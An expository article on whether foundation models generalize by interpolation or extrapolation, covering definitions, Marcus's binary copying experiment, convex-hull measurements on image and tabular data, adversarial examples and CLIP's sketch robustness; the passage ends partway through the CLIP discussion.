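# Interpolation and extrapolation as descriptions of how foundation models generalize

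## What interpolation and extrapolation mean, and what is in dispute

Interpolation means estimating an unknown value that lies between known ones, and extrapolation means estimating one that lies beyond them. A person who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock interpolates to estimate the temperature at one, and extrapolates to estimate the temperature at midnight. Machine learning researchers use the same terms to describe how a trained model handles inputs absent from its training data, and they disagree about which term describes the success of large models.

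The dispute now centers on foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then use for many tasks. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots are the familiar example. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses this broad data before any adjustment to particular tasks. During pretraining, an LLM predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, and each error leads to small corrections to its weights, the numbers inside the model.

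A common explanation for the success of foundation models is coverage, meaning how fully the training data represents the inputs a model will meet. If the data contains something close to almost every request, the model only has to fill small gaps. It should then struggle under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data people use it on. Inputs from a different distribution than the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the rest are in-distribution. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, notes that a model that predicts well only within the narrow range of its training data may fail catastrophically in a new setting. Opponents of the coverage explanation reply that images and texts have so many dimensions that practically no new input falls inside the training set, so any model that works at all must be extrapolating.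 Much of the disagreement is about what it means for an input to be "inside" the training set.

### Three senses of the two words

The geometric meaning is the oldest and most exact. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, treats each training input as a point with a list of coordinates. A convex combination of these points is a weighted average, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The convex hull is the set of all such averages. On a line it is the segment from the smallest training point to the largest, and in a plane it is a polygon. In the hull sense, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs and extrapolates when it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*.

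The support sense is defined by the training distribution rather than the particular training sample. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it could produce. Interpolation means that a new input lies within the training distribution's support, and extrapolation means that it lies outside. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) applies this sense to language models and adds a distance δ between a test sequence and the training support, where δ = 0 is interpolation.

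In the nearness sense, interpolation means that some training example is close to the new input under a stated measure of similarity. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) describes each task by a list of numbers and counts a task as outside when its distance from every training task exceeds a threshold ε. The paper calls the region within the threshold "training support", so readers cannot tell from the vocabulary alone which sense an author means.

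The three can give different answers for the same point. For example, suppose that a process produces only numbers from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10, and that four of them, 1, 2, 8 and 9, are the training inputs. A new input counts as near if it is within 1 of a training input.

| New input | Hull sense (1 to 9) | Support sense (0 to 2, 8 to 10) | Nearness sense (within 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | interpolation | extrapolation | interpolation |
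| 5 | interpolation | extrapolation | extrapolation |
| 9.5 | extrapolation | interpolation | interpolation |

The number 5 is in the middle of the hull, but the data provides no information about the region around it. The number 9.5 is outside the hull only because the sample happened to stop at 9. Reducing the threshold from 1 to 0.25 makes both 2.5 and 9.5 extrapolation in the nearness sense, even though the data hasn't changed.

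The senses also differ in what a person must know to apply them. The hull sense requires only the sample and a way of turning inputs into coordinates. The support sense requires knowledge of the generating process, which nobody can write down for the text of the internet. The nearness sense requires someone to choose a measure and a threshold.

The "interpolation regime", a common term in the technical literature, is unrelated to any of the three, and Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing them. A model is in this regime when it fits its training data with zero error. The term belongs to a debate about model size. Freeborn recounts that as a network grows, its error on new data often falls, rises around the "interpolation threshold", where training error first reaches zero, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The term describes how a model fits the examples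 it already has, not where a new input lies. A network can reproduce every training example and still go wrong on an input outside them.

### Marcus's even and odd numbers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did exactly that in an experiment that the interpolation side still cites. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network was tiny by present standards, with ten input units, ten output units, and ten hidden units between them. It mastered the task when trained on all 1,024 patterns. Marcus then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the network never received a 1 in the last position. Given a row of ten 1s, it replaced the last 1 with a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help. Adults to whom Marcus informally showed a five-digit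 version consistently copied the final 1.

The failure also appears with four digits, where the network generally turns 1111 into 1110, as Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, reports. At that size the mechanism is easy to follow by hand, especially without the hidden layer. Each output unit then adds up the four input digits, each multiplied by a weight, and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. After each example, back-propagation, the standard training method, changes every weight by this rule:

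change in weight = learning rate × error signal × value of the input digit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The output unit for the last digit starts with all its weights near zero, so its output is about 0.5. The training example is 1010, and the target for the last digit is 0. The error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. With a learning rate of 1, the weights from the first and third digits each fall by 0.125. The weights from the second and fourth digits don't change, because the rule multiplies the error signal by the input, and those inputs are 0. For the other even numbers, the target is also 0 and the output is always somewhat above 0, so the weights from the first three digits can only fall. The weight from the last digit never moves from its random starting value, because that digit is 0 in every even number.

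Suppose that after many rounds the three trained weights are −3 and the untouched one is 0.1. The input 1111 gives −3 − 3 − 3 + 0.1 = −8.9, which the squashing function turns into roughly 0.0001. The unit outputs 0, so the network's answer is 1110.

Adding a hidden layer does not fix the problem. The connections from the last input digit still never change, and training still adjusts the weights into the last output unit using only that unit's target. The other output units may have learned to copy perfectly, but nothing in the equations transfers what they learned to the last one. Marcus calls this training independence.

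The network's answer is consistent with its training data. The rules "copy all four digits" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" give the same answer on every even number, so both fit the training set without error, and no number of even examples can distinguish them. If anything, the data favor the second rule, since no training output ends in 1. Marcus agrees that the network's induction is reasonable and says it merely differs from the one people make. People and the network therefore differ in inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. People prefer to treat the four columns alike, a preference the network lacks.

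Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, built the preference into the network without changing the training data. They trained two networks without hidden layers to copy the sixteen even five-digit binary numbers (zero included) and tested them on the sixteen odd ones, averaging over 100 runs. An ordinary network scored 100 percent on the even numbers and 12 percent on the odd ones. A convolutional network, which uses the same weights at every digit position, scored 100 percent on both. With shared weights, whatever the network learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Coverage cannot explain the difference in scores, because both networks were trained on the same numbers.

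Marcus described the odd numbers as "outside" in a sense of his own. They lay outside the training space, which contains every input made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training. He linked this notion only informally to interpolation and extrapolation. If an ordinary network is trained on seven of the eight four-digit even binary numbers, with 0110 left out, it can usually handle 0110 but fails on 1111. The hull sense does not separate these two inputs. Binary strings are corners of a cube (here a four-dimensional one), and no corner is a weighted average of other corners, so both inputs lie outside the hull. Nearness, measured by counting differing digits, does not separate them either, because 0110 is one digit away from 0100 and 1111 is one digit away from 1110. The support sense does separate them, since a process that yields only even numbers could produce 0110 but never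 1111.

Ord draws the same line geometrically. He reserves "extrapolation" for points outside the convex hull that still lie in the flat space running through the data, and uses "hyperpolation" for points outside that space. If the data are even numbers written in binary, 0110 lies in their flat space because it equals 0100 + 0010 − 0000, digit by digit, whereas 1111 lies outside it because its last digit is 1. Ord thinks hyperpolation can succeed. For example, a hyperbola of lamplight on a wall suggests a cone of light in the room, because a cone is simpler than a hyperbola. But that guess relies on a preference for simple shapes, which is also an inductive bias.

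However, whether the support sense predicts correctly depends on how the numbers are encoded. Marcus points out that a network with a single input unit, whose activation is the number itself, and a single linear output unit can only learn a rule of the form y = mx + b. Trained to copy even numbers, it will copy 7 as well. A process that yields only even numbers could not produce a 7, so the support sense wrongly predicts failure. The hull sense correctly predicts success on 7, which lies between 6 and 8, but it also predicts trouble with numbers far larger than any in the training set, and the network copies those too.

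### The positions

Marcus still holds the general conclusion he drew from his experiment. In his interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he describes neural networks as good at interpolating functions and not very good at extrapolating them. He says the same of today's much deeper networks, which he thinks work well on or near their training data and break down far from it. He regards the failure on odd numbers as an early case of distribution shift. He argues that more data does not solve the underlying problem, and he would rather combine neural networks with classical, rule-based AI. He now describes extrapolation in terms of distance from the training data, which is not quite the notion he began with, because the odd numbers in his experiment were as close to the training data as possible when distance is counted in digits.

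Samadi and Schuppert (2025), in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks*, argue that AI algorithms, being universal machines, can only interpolate, and that extrapolation is "conceptually impossible" for them unless prior knowledge restricts what they can learn. They attribute the apparent successes of generative AI to local interpolation within the small, densely sampled regions where real data clusters. But they also say that in very high dimensions nobody can effectively decide whether a given point calls for interpolation or extrapolation. This makes their position hard to test, because any success can be counted as local interpolation and any failure as extrapolation, with no independent way to check the label.

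Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, offer a test. They claim that an LLM cannot generate valid scientific data for a task that lies outside the convex hull of its training data, needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or concerns events after the training data ends. They asked an LLM to write scripts to simulate measurements on a short circuit with diodes, once from basic parameters and once from the full experimental procedure, and compared the output with real measurements. The simulated voltage, current and resistance agreed with Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, whereas the real quantities, which were measured separately, deviated from it by about 6 × 10⁻³. When the prompt included the full procedure, the simulated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, in the wrong operating range.

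These failures are real, but they are weak evidence about the hull. The test uses a single circuit, which the paper says meets all three conditions at once, so the result cannot show which one caused the failures. The paper also places the ordinary form of Ohm's law inside the hull because it is common in textbooks, which is a fact about frequency, not geometry. An error of 10⁻¹⁷ is about the size of the rounding error when a script computes one quantity from the other two, which suggests that the script omitted measurement noise.

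The contrary slogan, that high-dimensional learning is always extrapolation, comes from Balestriero and colleagues, among them Yann LeCun. It relies on the hull sense, in which the number of examples needed to enclose new points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They claim that models in current use are extrapolating and that this does not indicate how well a model generalizes. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) repeats the geometric point as a reason to design methods for inputs outside the training support. The slogan does not rebut Marcus, because the hull sense puts new even numbers and new odd numbers in the same class and so does not address the contrast he found between them.

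Several authors take a position between the two camps. Freeborn judges that both are probably right, because most predictions lie outside the convex hull but close to interpolation along the lower-dimensional surface on which natural data tends to lie, a view he takes from the AI researcher François Chollet. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, describe what LLMs do as "context-directed extrapolation". Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", an LLM answers 12. The most likely continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text is surely 11, so the model is doing more than repeating common sequences. The examples in the prompt direct it to a modified addition, a + b + 1, which it builds from what it learned in training. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues hold that this ability has limits and that more training will not extend it indefinitely.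 Part of their evidence comes from a puzzle about planning how to stack colored blocks, in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved at best 35.6 percent of the problems. When the experimenters replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones but kept the problems' structure, its score on prompts without a worked example fell to zero.

That result fits the theory, but many other results would too, because the theory does not predict how far a model can extrapolate from a given body of data. The paper also concedes that truly novel test problems are hard to find because much training data is secret.

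A last group doubts that the distinction helps predict performance. Balestriero and colleagues also belong to this group, since they present their result as a challenge to the usual definition. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes their geometry. He found that activity in the last hidden layer of typical networks occupies a low-dimensional space, and reports that most test points there lie in the hull of the training points. He still partly shares their doubt, concluding that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

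The work of Mitchell and Bowers suggests that a better criterion would have to take into account the type of model as well as the distance from the training data. They tested two networks on the same odd numbers, at the same distance from the same data, and only one failed. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* offers a definition that includes both factors. It defines extrapolation uncertainty as the worst error, within a distance δ of the training support, among all models of a given class that fit the support perfectly. In the copying task, the ordinary networks include one that fits every even number and gets every odd number wrong, so the uncertainty is large one digit away. For the networks with shared weights it is zero, because fitting the even numbers forces them to copy everywhere. Applying the definition requires knowing what the model class allows, and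 nobody has a usable description of that for a foundation model with billions of weights.

### Two questions for every case

For people who rely on a model, whether interpolation accurately describes how it generalizes matters less than whether that description helps them predict what the model will do. Two questions therefore apply to each case below. Did the description predict where the model failed, using a definition of "inside the training data" set beforehand? And did more data remove the failure or only move it elsewhere?

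For the copying network, the answer to the first question is yes, provided that "inside" means inside Marcus's training space and the network has separate weights for each digit. The answer to the second depends on which data one adds. More even numbers would not have helped. Marcus argues by the same reasoning that a network trained on "an X is an X" for 999 different words would still fail on the thousandth. Adding the odd numbers fixed the copying failure completely. But when Marcus took a network that had learned to copy both even and odd numbers and trained it on only even numbers to reverse the order of the digits, it could not reverse the odd ones.

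## Testing whether new images fall inside the training set

Marcus's copying networks had at most ten inputs, while even a small color photograph has thousands, one for each red, green and blue value of each pixel. Balestriero and colleagues measured how often new images fall inside the convex hull of the training set for three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small color photographs) and ImageNet (about a million larger photographs). They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies inside the hull of a training set of realistic size. They base their slogan that high-dimensional learning is always extrapolation on this result.

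### How to tell inside from outside

In two dimensions, a person can draw the hull and look. In thousands of dimensions nobody can list the faces of the hull, but checking a single point does not require them. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, set up the check as a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. Given training points x₁ to xₙ and a new point z, the solver looks for weights y₁ to yₙ, none of them negative, such that

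y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ = z

y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ = 1

If such weights exist, z is a weighted average of training points and lies inside the hull. If none exist, it lies outside.

If the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the new point (1, 1) is inside, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The point (3, 3) is outside, because it would need a weight of 3/4 on (4, 0) and another 3/4 on (0, 4), and the weights must add up to 1. The line where the coordinates add up to 5 also shows this, since all three training points are on one side and (3, 3) is on the other. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) uses this second version of the test, which works in any number of dimensions. A point is outside exactly when some flat surface separates it from the whole training set.

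If a set of weights reproduces every coordinate of z, it also reproduces any subset of them. Discarding coordinates can therefore move a point from outside the hull to inside it, but never the other way.

### Why ordinary samples are too small

The separating surface also explains why the hull needs so many points. Suppose every coordinate of every point comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In d dimensions, a new point is typically about √d from the center. The training points' positions along the direction from the center to the new point follow the same bell curve. If none of them reaches √d, a flat surface just short of the new point separates it from all of them.

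With 4 dimensions the distance is 2, and about one training point in 44 gets that far. With 30 dimensions the distance is 5.5, and about one in 50 million does. With 100 dimensions it is 10, and about one in 10²³ does. The sample has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to block even this one cut, and a point is inside the hull only if every possible cut is blocked.

Before the slogan appeared, Krueger and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that for data of high intrinsic dimension, generalization requires extrapolation even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. They credit the point to a 2009 book by Hastie and colleagues. Their reason is that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary. In a ball of d dimensions, the share of the volume within 90 percent of the radius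 is 0.9ᵈ, which is 4 percent in 30 dimensions and 0.003 percent in 100. Most new points therefore fall in a thin outer shell, outside the convex hull of a modest sample.

A few factors, such as the lighting and the camera angle, might account for most of the variation among photographs of one object, so the images would lie on a thin, curved surface in pixel space with few dimensions of its own. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether such structure makes new points more likely to fall inside the training set, using simulations of three kinds of data with 500,000 trials. The first kind was bell-curve data in d dimensions. The second lay on a curve that wound through all d dimensions, so that a single number fixed each point's position. For both, the sample needed to keep a constant share of new points inside grew exponentially with d. The third was bell-curve data in a flat four-dimensional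 subspace of a larger space, and there the required sample stayed the same however many dimensions the larger space had. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the required sample depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, not the number of factors behind it.

This happens because averages of points on a curve generally fall off the curve. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a circle. Any average of different points on a circle lies strictly inside it, so a new point on the circle is outside the hull of the sample, however large the sample is. The circle also shows that interpolation depends on the shape of the data as well as the dimension of the flat subspace containing it. That dimension is only two, so interpolation should be easy, yet no finite sample is enough.

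### The quoted theorem

Balestriero and colleagues support their claim by citing a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, the probability that a new point lies inside the convex hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. The threshold is about 1,100 points for d = 30 and about 10¹³ for d = 100.

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" credits Bárány and Füredi with its theorem on whether a new point falls inside the convex hull of N existing points. Their 1988 result is instead about whether all N points are in convex position, meaning that none lies in the hull of the others. This is almost certain when N is slightly below 2^(d/2), and almost certainly false once N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2) × d^(3/4). But when it is false, it follows only that at least one of the N points lies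 inside the hull of the rest, which is much weaker than saying that the next point will.

Four random points in a square show the difference. A formula that Balestriero and colleagues quote elsewhere in the paper gives a probability of 25/36 that the four are in convex position. Otherwise, with probability 11/36, or about 31 percent, one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Each point is equally likely to be the one inside, so the chance that a particular new point falls inside the triangle of three earlier ones is a quarter of 31 percent, or under 8 percent. With thousands or millions of points, the gap between the two probabilities can be very large.

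Half of the quoted theorem survives. If all the points, including the new one, are in convex position, then the new one is outside, so small samples do leave new points outside. The other half, that a sample just above the threshold is enough, is wrong. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the answer to the question that Balestriero and colleagues were asking. In high dimensions, when

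N = (d/2x)^(d/2)

the hull fills on average a share of about e^(−x) of the ball. For the hull to fill half the ball, x must be about 0.69. That requires about 10²⁰ points in 30 dimensions and about 10⁹³ in 100. The formula is exact only in the limit of many dimensions, so the figure for 30 is rough, but it is nowhere near 1,100.

The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion for a ball, since interpolation is even harder than the paper claims, but it does not carry over to every shape. In *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid picked random corners of a d-dimensional cube and showed that their hull goes from filling almost none of the cube to filling almost all of it at about 1.213ᵈ corners. In 100 dimensions that is about 250 million corners, which would be a large but feasible dataset. But a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, where even this lower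 threshold is about 10²⁵⁸ corners.

### Measurements on images

Balestriero and colleagues reduced the number of pixel values in the raw images, either by cutting out a patch from the center or by smoothing and shrinking the whole picture. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of values increased, and it became negligible well before the full image size. Their largest versions had 147 values, which is 19 percent of the values in an MNIST image and less than 1 percent of those in an ImageNet image.

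Defenders of interpolation can argue that the test should use a network's embeddings instead of raw pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents an input internally, and new images may fall between the old ones there. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18, a common image network that gives 512 numbers per image. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers at random and tested hull membership in those. For comparison, they did the same with 512 random weighted sums of the pixels. The table gives the average share of test images inside the hull.

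| Dataset (training images) | Embedding | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000) | random sums | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST (50,000) | pretrained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (50,000) | random sums | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR (50,000) | pretrained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (1 million) | random sums | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet (1 million) | pretrained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

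Discarding coordinates can move a test image inside the training set but never outside it, so the shares inside must be even lower when all 512 numbers are used. Pretraining does not reliably raise the share either. On ImageNet, at 30 dimensions, fewer test images fell inside when the trained network was used than when random sums of pixels were used.

The last row is also evidence against the quoted theorem. A million training images is about 900 times the supposed threshold for 30 dimensions, yet 99 percent of the test images were outside. The formula of Bonnet and colleagues gives about 0.3 percent inside for a million points in 30 dimensions. This is much closer to the measured 1 percent, although the formula assumes that points are distributed uniformly in a ball, and embeddings are not.

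The intuition that models interpolate may come partly from the flat maps researchers often use to inspect high-dimensional data. Techniques such as t-SNE make these maps by trying to keep neighboring points together. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight such techniques to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the convex hull of the others, but on the maps many appeared to be surrounded by other corners.

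### Outside, but not far outside

Yousefzadeh had already found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 (the ten-class version of CIFAR) lies outside the hull of its training set. To measure how far outside, he searched for the weighted blend of training images closest to each test image. He measured distance as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values, which range from 0 to 255.

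In CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 from the hull, which is less than the average distance between two training images (4,838). Distances between training images ranged from 701 to 13,621. With shuffled pixel values or random images instead, the test points lay much farther from the hull. The closeness of the real test images therefore reflects a relation between the training and test sets rather than a general property of the space.

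The nearest point of the hull was usually a blend of only a few training images, 26 in one example, and it was considerably closer to the test image than any single training image. In earlier work, Yousefzadeh and a colleague compressed each MNIST digit to 100 numbers and measured its distance to the hull of each class of training digits. Those distances predicted the correct label for more than 98.5 percent of the test digits.

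These results favor a version of the nearness sense that measures distance to blends of training images. But Yousefzadeh does not think the remaining gap is negligible. Moving a test image to the hull changed visible parts of the object in it, not just background noise. All CIFAR-10 test images were also outside the hull when represented by the 64 numbers that a trained ResNet computed just before its final classification. Bonnasse-Gahot reported the opposite for the last hidden layer, but he looked at the low-dimensional space that the layer's activity occupies. Both can be right, because dropping coordinates can move points into the hull but not out of it.

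A model's behavior outside the hull depends on its inductive bias, because many decision boundaries can fit the training points equally well and disagree elsewhere. A classifier divides the whole input space into regions, one or more per class, and the boundaries between the regions continue beyond the training data. Yousefzadeh gives an example with two classes of points in a plane and a curved boundary, a polynomial of degree 7, that separates them perfectly. Adding higher powers to the polynomial can bend the boundary outside the hull while hardly changing it inside. He saw the same with small neural networks, where different training procedures led to different boundaries outside the hull although all of them separated the training points without error.

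*Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) goes further and argues that a model can extrapolate only if it has more parameters than the training data require. The proof supports the narrower claim that spare parameters are needed to reshape the boundary outside the hull without changing it inside. A model can also succeed outside the hull without spare parameters. Marcus's network with a single input unit had only two parameters, and it copied numbers far beyond its training range because a straight line was the right function.

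### Whether being outside makes a difference

Whether an image falls outside the training set's hull cannot predict whether a model will fail on it, because practically every test image is outside, including those the model classifies correctly. Yousefzadeh in effect concedes this when he distinguishes moderate extrapolation within a model's "scope" from extrapolation beyond it. A model trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat. The digit and an ordinary test photograph are both outside the hull, but the digit is also outside the model's scope. Yousefzadeh admits that drawing an exact line around that scope is not easy.

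Hull membership also cannot explain why a classifier improves when its developers add training images. In a 100-dimensional ball, practically every new point falls outside the hull of a million points, and this is still true with a billion.

Tables of measurements allow a fairer test because they have fewer columns than an image has pixels, and new points often fall both inside and outside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues compared three standard classifiers on 109 such datasets using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Logistic regression averaged 0.82 inside the hull and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82. All three did worse outside the hull but still worked there. The hull itself may not be responsible for the difference, since points outside it also tend to be far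 from most of the data. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull, close to known examples, than on a point in a sparse region inside it.

More recent results are consistent with this. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) propose a way for models to estimate their own uncertainty in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, and they tested it partly on eight tabular datasets from science and engineering. They trained a separate network on each dataset and counted the test points inside the hull, after reducing the inputs to the directions that carry 99 percent of their variance. The next table lists the share of test points inside the hull and the network's error for each dataset. An error of 1 is about what a model would get by always guessing the average.

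| Dataset | Test points inside the hull | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Naval | 99.6% | 0.18 |
| Protein | 98.0% | 0.59 |
| Power | 97.4% | 0.21 |
| Yacht | 83.2% | 0.05 |
| Energy | 82.3% | 0.07 |
| Concrete | 63.5% | 0.32 |
| Kin8nm | 51.5% | 0.26 |
| Wine | 46.0% | 0.79 |

Wine has the smallest share of test points inside the hull and the largest error, as the hull sense of interpolation would suggest. But Protein, with nearly every test point inside, has the second-largest error, more than twice that of Kin8nm, where almost half the points are outside. Some quantities are noisier than others, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect of the hull, but it does show that a high share inside does not guarantee accuracy.

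Yadav and colleagues also forced the networks to extrapolate by removing from the training data the rows with the highest values of one feature, about a tenth of the table, and testing on those. Every such test point exceeds all the training values of that feature, so it lies outside the hull. The effect varied widely between datasets, even though all the removed points count as extrapolation in the hull sense. On Energy, intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time did so for 88 percent of ordinary test points and 12 percent of the removed ones. On Kin8nm, the figure fell only from 76 to 72 percent.

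Besides excluding nearly all the real images that a classifier will encounter, the hull includes a vast number of blended images that it won't. For example, if a training set contains a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck, an equal blend of the two is inside the hull. This blend has no correct label, and it would count as extrapolation under the support sense because the process that generates photographs could not have produced it.

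### Dependence on the coordinates

Hull membership also depends on how the data is represented. In the Naval dataset, 99.6 percent of test points are inside the hull in the reduced space, but only 1.3 percent are inside it in all 14 features. Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the inputs being nearly two-dimensional. The training points lie close to a flat sheet, so a new point slightly above or below the sheet is outside the hull, even if its position is otherwise central. The directions that the reduction discards carry just 1 percent of the variance, but including them puts almost every test point outside the hull.

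Barbiero and colleagues found the same pattern across their 109 datasets. For each dataset, they counted the directions needed to capture 90 percent of the variance and divided by the number of features. Datasets with a higher ratio tended to have a larger share of test points inside the hull (correlation 0.81). When the ratio is low, the training points lie close to a thin slice of the space, and a new point can easily fall outside it. However, the share inside also tended to be larger when features within a class were more correlated, which Barbiero and colleagues could explain only tentatively.

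Transforming a single coordinate can have the same effect without discarding anything. Let the training points be (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the new point (1, 1). The new point is outside the hull because it is not on the segment between the training points, whose midpoint is (1, 2). Now replace the second coordinate with its square root. The training points become (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the new point, still (1, 1), is exactly halfway between them. The objects have not changed, and a model could learn from either description. Rescaling or shifting a coordinate, such as switching from meters to feet, never changes which points are inside the hull. But a nonlinear change such as the square root can turn extrapolation into interpolation, so whether an input is outside the hull depends on how it is represented, and scientists can choose a representation that suits their purposes.

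### Close inputs that models get wrong

Yousefzadeh's test images were close to the hull, but distance from the training data in pixel space is a poor measure of difficulty. He notes that changing the background behind a cat, or moving the cat across the picture, shifts the image a long way without changing the right answer.

Errors also occur very close to familiar images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. According to Yousefzadeh, for any image that a model classifies correctly, there are infinitely many others that look the same but that it misclassifies.

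A calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Someone then changes every value by 4 steps out of 255, which is hardly visible. If the direction of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 2. If each change follows the sign of its weight, the total moves by 123. In both cases the new image is about 222 away from the original, so distance alone doesn't distinguish the two alterations. That distance is less than a third of the distance between the two closest training images in CIFAR-10. A deep network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but small changes can accumulate in it in a similar way.

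A trained network's features might give a better measure of distance than pixels. Yousefzadeh's later paper reports that two images can be close in pixels but far apart in the network's 64 features, or the reverse. Adversarial inputs lie recognizably close to class boundaries in those features, which can help detect them, while closeness to a boundary in pixel space does not help. But the features come from the same model whose errors the measure is supposed to predict, so the distances reflect how the model represents an image as well as what was in its training data.

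Adversarial examples are also not representative of the inputs models receive, because someone has searched for inputs that cause errors. They show that a model can be wrong even when an input is close to its training data, but they don't show whether models are right more often on closer inputs. To find that out, researchers have to vary the similarity between training and test images and measure accuracy.

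## An image model that recognizes drawings

Two research groups in Germany did this with CLIP, an image model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP recognizes sketches far better than earlier models trained almost entirely on photographs. Many researchers took this as evidence of out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, the ability to stay accurate under distribution shift. This assumes sketches were outside CLIP's training distribution, which researchers rarely checked.

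### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. One part of the model turns an image into an embedding, and another part turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of a and b drawn as arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

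OpenAI's *CLIP* describes a training task in which the model receives an image and picks the text that belongs to it out of 32,768 candidates. Training uses a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity between an image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

Once CLIP is trained, anyone can use it to build a classifier by writing down the names of the classes. To tell dogs from cats, CLIP compares the embedding of a picture with the embeddings of "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the more similar text. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP gets no examples or training for that task.

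ImageNet-Sketch is a test set of about 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object as ImageNet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, the best CLIP model scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet and 60.2 percent on the sketches. Models trained on ImageNet lose far more accuracy than CLIP when tested on sketches instead of photographs.

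OpenAI suggested that earlier models had "cheated" by being trained for one benchmark, like a student who studies only past exams. To test this, it trained a classifier on CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 percent, but average accuracy on seven other datasets meant to measure robustness did not improve.

OpenAI's own publications contain evidence for the competing explanation, coverage, which is that CLIP's training data already included drawings. CLIP read only 88 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, while people read 99.75 percent correctly, and OpenAI described this as poor generalization to images missing from the training data. The 2021 paper also suggested that CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R, a test set of art and other depictions of ImageNet objects, was probably due to creative content in its training data.

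### Effective robustness

A model that is better on photographs is usually also better on sketches, so comparing raw sketch scores can mislead. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers take many models trained on ImageNet and fit a function β that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test set from its accuracy on ImageNet. For a new model f, effective robustness is

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the shifted set − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet)

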